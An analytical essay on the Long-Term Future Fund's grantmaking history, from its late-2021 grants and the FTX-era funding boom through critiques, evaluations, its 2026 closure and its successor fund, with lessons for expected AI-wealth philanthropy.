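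The shortage eased quickly. By mid-September, donations and Open Philanthropy's matching money had brought in about $3.3 million. Zhang and colleagues report that the bar peaked around that time and then returned to about its early 2023 level, which would be roughly 2.5. An application scoring 2.2 would still have failed. The managers had also become stricter about research into the inner workings of AI models, because other funders had started to pay for it.

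In *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), the Long-Term Future Fund described nine fictional grants at or just below its bar, but it did not give a new threshold. One would pay $105,000 for ten months of work on safety standards for DNA synthesis by someone who had already published on the subject and advised companies and government agencies. Another would pay $40,000 towards a year of doctoral research on the security of advanced biotechnology by someone who had helped carry out national biosecurity policy.

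These applicants look considerably stronger than the ones in the 2023 examples between 2.0 and 2.5. Some of the difference may be due to the fuller descriptions, since Zhang and Parikh said little about each person's record. One reader complained that it was impossible to tell which of the nine the fund would have accepted. Even so, a year of support for an experienced biosecurity researcher could be a borderline case in 2024, three years after the fund paid for a whole undergraduate degree in the same field.

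The managers were still reluctant to lower the bar when they closed the fund in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they divided the money partly so they could spend it all without lowering the bar much. They planned to distribute about three-quarters themselves, mostly through a new joint platform for funders that Habryka had started. The rest went to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

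When EA Funds announced the successor, it argued for spending early because it expects much more money to arrive from people who have grown rich from AI. It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. New organisations take time to build, so EA Funds wants to make small grants now so that there are organisations ready to use the larger sums. If those sums don't arrive, some of the new organisations will compete for money in another shortage.

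## How was the generosity of this period judged afterward?

Criticism of the spending began while money was still plentiful. In the spring of 2022, after the LTFF paid its late-2021 grants but before the report on them appeared, people on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, argued about how easy money was affecting the movement. Jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) lists seven posts from that spring, including ones by George Rosenfeld, Ben Kuhn and William MacAskill.

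Rosenfeld worried that the spending could drive away people who cared most about helping others, because outsiders and even some committed members saw free flights, restaurant dinners and student retreats as wasteful and self-serving. He also thought that a first-year student who could get pay, travel and meals for running a longtermist group had little reason to examine longtermism closely. He had met organisers who doubted the view but went along with it for the money. He still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile. During the movement's frugal years, by contrast, one commenter had doubted that members took their ideals seriously because the movement was reluctant to pay for useful things.

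Kuhn thought opportunists were a bigger danger. He made a comparison with large companies, where managers who care only about their own advancement tend to beat those who care about the company's goals, and keep bad news from anyone who could remove them. In a charitable movement, he argued, grift would grow until it took nearly the whole budget, rather than settling at a tolerable share. His evidence was thin. He had heard third-hand remarks that money was easy to get, and one well-funded person had admitted to him that the case for their work was weak by the donors' own standards. Commenters replied that people needed results to get a second grant, and that funders still turned down many committed applicants.

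MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, was at least as worried about failing to use the money as about wasting it. He argued that failing to use it would be a less visible mistake, and perhaps a more likely one. He thought that long desk research into small and medium grants had become less valuable, and that funding a project to see if it worked had become more valuable. The LTFF had already treated some of its smallest grants as tests of this kind in late 2021.

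Bergal shared some of Kuhn's concern, at least about undergraduate degrees. MacAskill warned that funding could fall sharply if FTX crashed, and it collapsed six months later. A commenter on Jenn's essay liked MacAskill's piece but thought it left out the question of whether the donors had made their money ethically. Jenn thinks the movement never finished working out how abundant money affects a community that relies on trust.

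### The video game grant

In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off even when that would stop it from reaching its goal. The grant came after the December 2021 round, so it is evidence only about the wider period. It was about 1 percent of what the fund gave away in 2022.

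In June 2024, a critic writing in *Review of Past Grants* found no trace of the game. The studio's only release was a city-building simulator from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic doubted that even a finished game would have justified the cost, because the YouTuber Robert Miles had already explained the problem to the public in 2017, and $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The critic said that many other grants to digital creators, career changers and independent researchers had also been disappointing, but did not list them. The critic argued that donors expected analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

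Habryka, the main evaluator, agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it at the "very peak" of abundant funding, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find. But he regarded failure as the normal outcome for an early-stage project, and noted that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. He also told readers who wanted GiveWell's rigour not to give to the LTFF, saying nobody could offer such analysis for work on the long-term future.

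This is the usual defence of hits-based giving, funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Funders can use it to excuse any single failure, so it is only convincing if the successes exist. One commenter made this point and suggested that funders label their risky bets in advance and pay an outsider to count the successes.

It is also unclear how much a finished game would have achieved. Another member of the fund's staff was sceptical of the whole genre, citing *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips. It drew more than 450,000 players in eleven days and conveyed the main ideas well, but the staff member knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Another commenter knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

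Someone else asked whether the fund had paid in stages and whether it could get the money back. Parikh answered that the fund had used staged payments before but not for this grant, and said they might have been a good idea. He attributed the decision partly to how much longtermist money was available at the time. The abundant funding therefore seems to have made the fund less strict about the grant's terms as well as about which project it chose.

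Parikh would now try to tie payments for a similar project to concrete results, though agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The fund's agreements often allowed it to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress, but he was reluctant to do so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand. He believed the studio had worked the hours it promised, and his impression was that people whose longtermist projects failed tended to be overworked rather than idle.

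### Two former managers look back

Bergal gave a more favourable view of the whole fund when she stepped down in August 2023. She guessed that its overall impact had been positive and saw no particular reason to think that the quality of its grants had declined. Her criticisms were mostly about slow and unreliable replies to applicants, and she took a fair share of the blame, as the person most responsible for the growth in applications.

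These delays had more to do with the end of the boom than with the boom itself. After FTX collapsed, the fund received more applications, scarce money made each decision harder, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. Bergal didn't compare the results of grants from different years, so her view of their quality is an informed impression.

She named seven public grantees that stood out to her:

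- Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events
- AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project
- the AI researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy
- SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers

None of them is on the public December 2021 list, but this is only weak evidence against the round. If seven standouts were distributed at random among the several hundred grants the fund had made by then, a batch of this size would contain none of them about half the time. Bergal also made her choice less than two years after the round, which is early to judge students and new researchers.

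Rebecca Kagan, another former manager, was more critical in a comment on Bergal's post. She wrote that managers had a lot of power but little time, training or support, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. This made it easy to fund people already in the movement and its neighbouring communities, and much harder to spot promising people outside them. New organisations with large budgets took longer to evaluate, so the fund favoured individuals or relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion. Kagan left because she was busy on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. She decided not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

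The late-2021 grants fit her description fairly well. Habryka funded Eziz and Manheim largely because he trusted other people's interest in them. Bergal and colleagues report that Hubinger approved $44,552 for an anonymous project on AI safety infrastructure largely because another fund within EA Funds recommended it. A trusted colleague's reference can be the best available evidence about someone with a short record, so relying on one was not necessarily careless. But it gives an advantage to applicants who know people the fund managers trust. The PIBBSS fellowship is a partial exception, because it was meant to attract researchers from outside the field.

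Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal doubted this would work. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent proposals or missed serious problems. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she had to read the whole application herself, which slowed the process further. But she agreed that a full-time chair might help.

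### Reports and evaluations

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the fund published less about its decisions as it grew. Evan Gaensbauer, the reader who had asked about the eight-month delay to the late-2021 report, said he had met dozens of people who hesitated to apply because they knew too little about what the fund wanted. He suggested paying an assistant to help with the reports and was willing to contribute some of his own money. Parikh, who saw the reports as competing with grantmaking, did not think assistants would speed up the reports much, because only the managers who had made the decisions could explain them.

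The write-ups were also shorter than in earlier years, which Bergal attributed to more grants and limited time. She later stopped requiring such reports and replaced them with a public database. She had hoped that managers would publish their reasoning voluntarily, but later realised they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged it. She also let more grantees stay out of the public record, and grants the fund did not report publicly made up 11 percent of its recommended funding between January 2022 and April 2023.

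Bergal defended these changes because she thought the fund did more good by making grants than by informing the public. Her argument has some merit, since a manager with five hours a week can't do both well. But the changes left a thinner record of the fund's reasoning for 2022, when money was most plentiful, than for the round before.

There was even less information about results. Grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months, which helped managers judge later applications. But a commenter on the video game dispute had looked in 2022 for public assessments of completed grants and found none from EA Funds. By then, EA Funds had received roughly $50 million in donations. Habryka said he was sad about this, and that better public retrospectives would be one of his top priorities if he had more time.

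Commenters suggested spending between 2 and 8 percent of the budget on evaluation. At 2 percent, evaluating the late-2021 round would have cost about $42,000, slightly less than the fund paid for Eziz's apprenticeship.

Another commenter pointed out that one outside evaluation did exist. In 2021 Sempere had reviewed the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched briefly online for each grantee and compared what he found with the purpose of the grant. He skipped five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 as follows.

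| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations, but they received 41 percent of the money. Leaving out the grants with very little information raises both figures to nearly two-thirds. Sempere found that some grantees he followed up with had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of online traces did not always mean failure. This also calls for some caution about the missing video game.

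Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, to avoid embarrassing people whose risky projects had failed. One covered a $39,000 grant to Miles, whose videos went from about 20,000 views on average to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected.

He found the overall result a little disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The categories can't resolve this because they show how well each grant met its own aims, not how much good it did. Another commenter noted that a single grant could account for 99 percent of the total impact without changing the table. The evaluation is also weak evidence about late 2021, because Habryka was the only one of that round's four evaluators who had worked on the earlier grants.

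Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, published a newer assessment in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. Its researchers recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and gave it half the budget of their own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. They thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and they knew of no clearly better alternative, but they wanted it to keep more and better records of its reasoning. The assessment advised donors on where to give in 2023, when the LTFF was short of money, and did not count how many past grants had succeeded.

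### The closure and the new fund

The LTFF closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The late-2021 round accounts for about 4 percent of the grants and 6 percent of the money.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh wrote that other funders now made many grants of the kind the fund had pioneered, and that its managers had found more valuable uses for their time. He also wrote that the grants that most excited him were often unusual ones, such as grants to companies or for work close to politics, and that these created the most legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time he found himself limiting which grants he would consider in order to suit the Centre.

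The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second grantmaker, which is close to what Kagan had recommended. Parikh still has doubts about full-time grantmaking, because he thinks people who spend their days evaluating proposals lose touch with research and with running organisations. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who mostly did the kind of work they funded.

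EA Funds promises quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause and grant size, an impact assessment and selected write-ups. It planned to publish the first before the end of 2026. It gave the fund a new name because it thought the LTFF's record belonged to particular people and the new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can took the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and will not carry its old recommendation over to the new fund, which has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027.

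Its scope is also narrower. It supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI, which would rule out the biology degree and probably the study of island refuges. It expects most grants to be under $150,000, so the three largest grants of late 2021 would be unusually big.

Habryka's funding platform waived up to about $140,000 in fees for distributing the LTFF's remaining money, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but thought the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Kagan had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

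### Lessons for the next boom

Several writers have compared the expected AI wealth with the FTX period. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, that would be about $37.8 billion. In 2022, MacAskill had put the whole fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion.

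This money should be safer to accept, because Anthropic sells a real product and courts would have no obvious reason to reclaim donations from legitimately earned shares. Still, the pledges may not be legally enforceable, and the shares could lose value before the donors sell them.

One proposed lesson from FTX is to save more during a boom. A commenter on Jenn's essay thought that people following this advice in 2022 could have set aside much of the FTX money. Another replied that the Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million, and that the FTX estate was especially likely to reclaim unspent grants. Saving would have worked better for the LTFF's money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which carried no such risk.

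Conflicts of interest may be a harder problem this time. Anthropic's employees are likely to donate to organisations that assess the safety of Anthropic's models, and those organisations may hesitate to criticise a company whose staff fund them. One commenter on Jenn's essay worried more about this than about a student faking interest to get a free trip. They suggested that organisations disclose how much money they receive from people with large stakes in AI companies, and limit the share of their budgets that it makes up. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, recommended in *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026) that organisations spend more on conflict-of-interest policies, legal compliance and checking new hires for past misconduct.

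People also disagree about who should distribute the money. *incoming money integrity and collective action problems* (2026) argues that charities should not all pitch Anthropic's employees directly, since most of them are busy and would prefer to find a fund manager they trust. One commenter objected that the managers of the existing funds think too much alike and that relying on them would put power in the hands of a few dozen people. This commenter preferred FTX's system of "regrantors", individuals whom the Future Fund authorised to recommend grants, and was willing to accept some grift in return for more experiments. Another commenter, who had almost received a grant this way, also wanted more regrantors but guessed that the system had wasted a lot of money.
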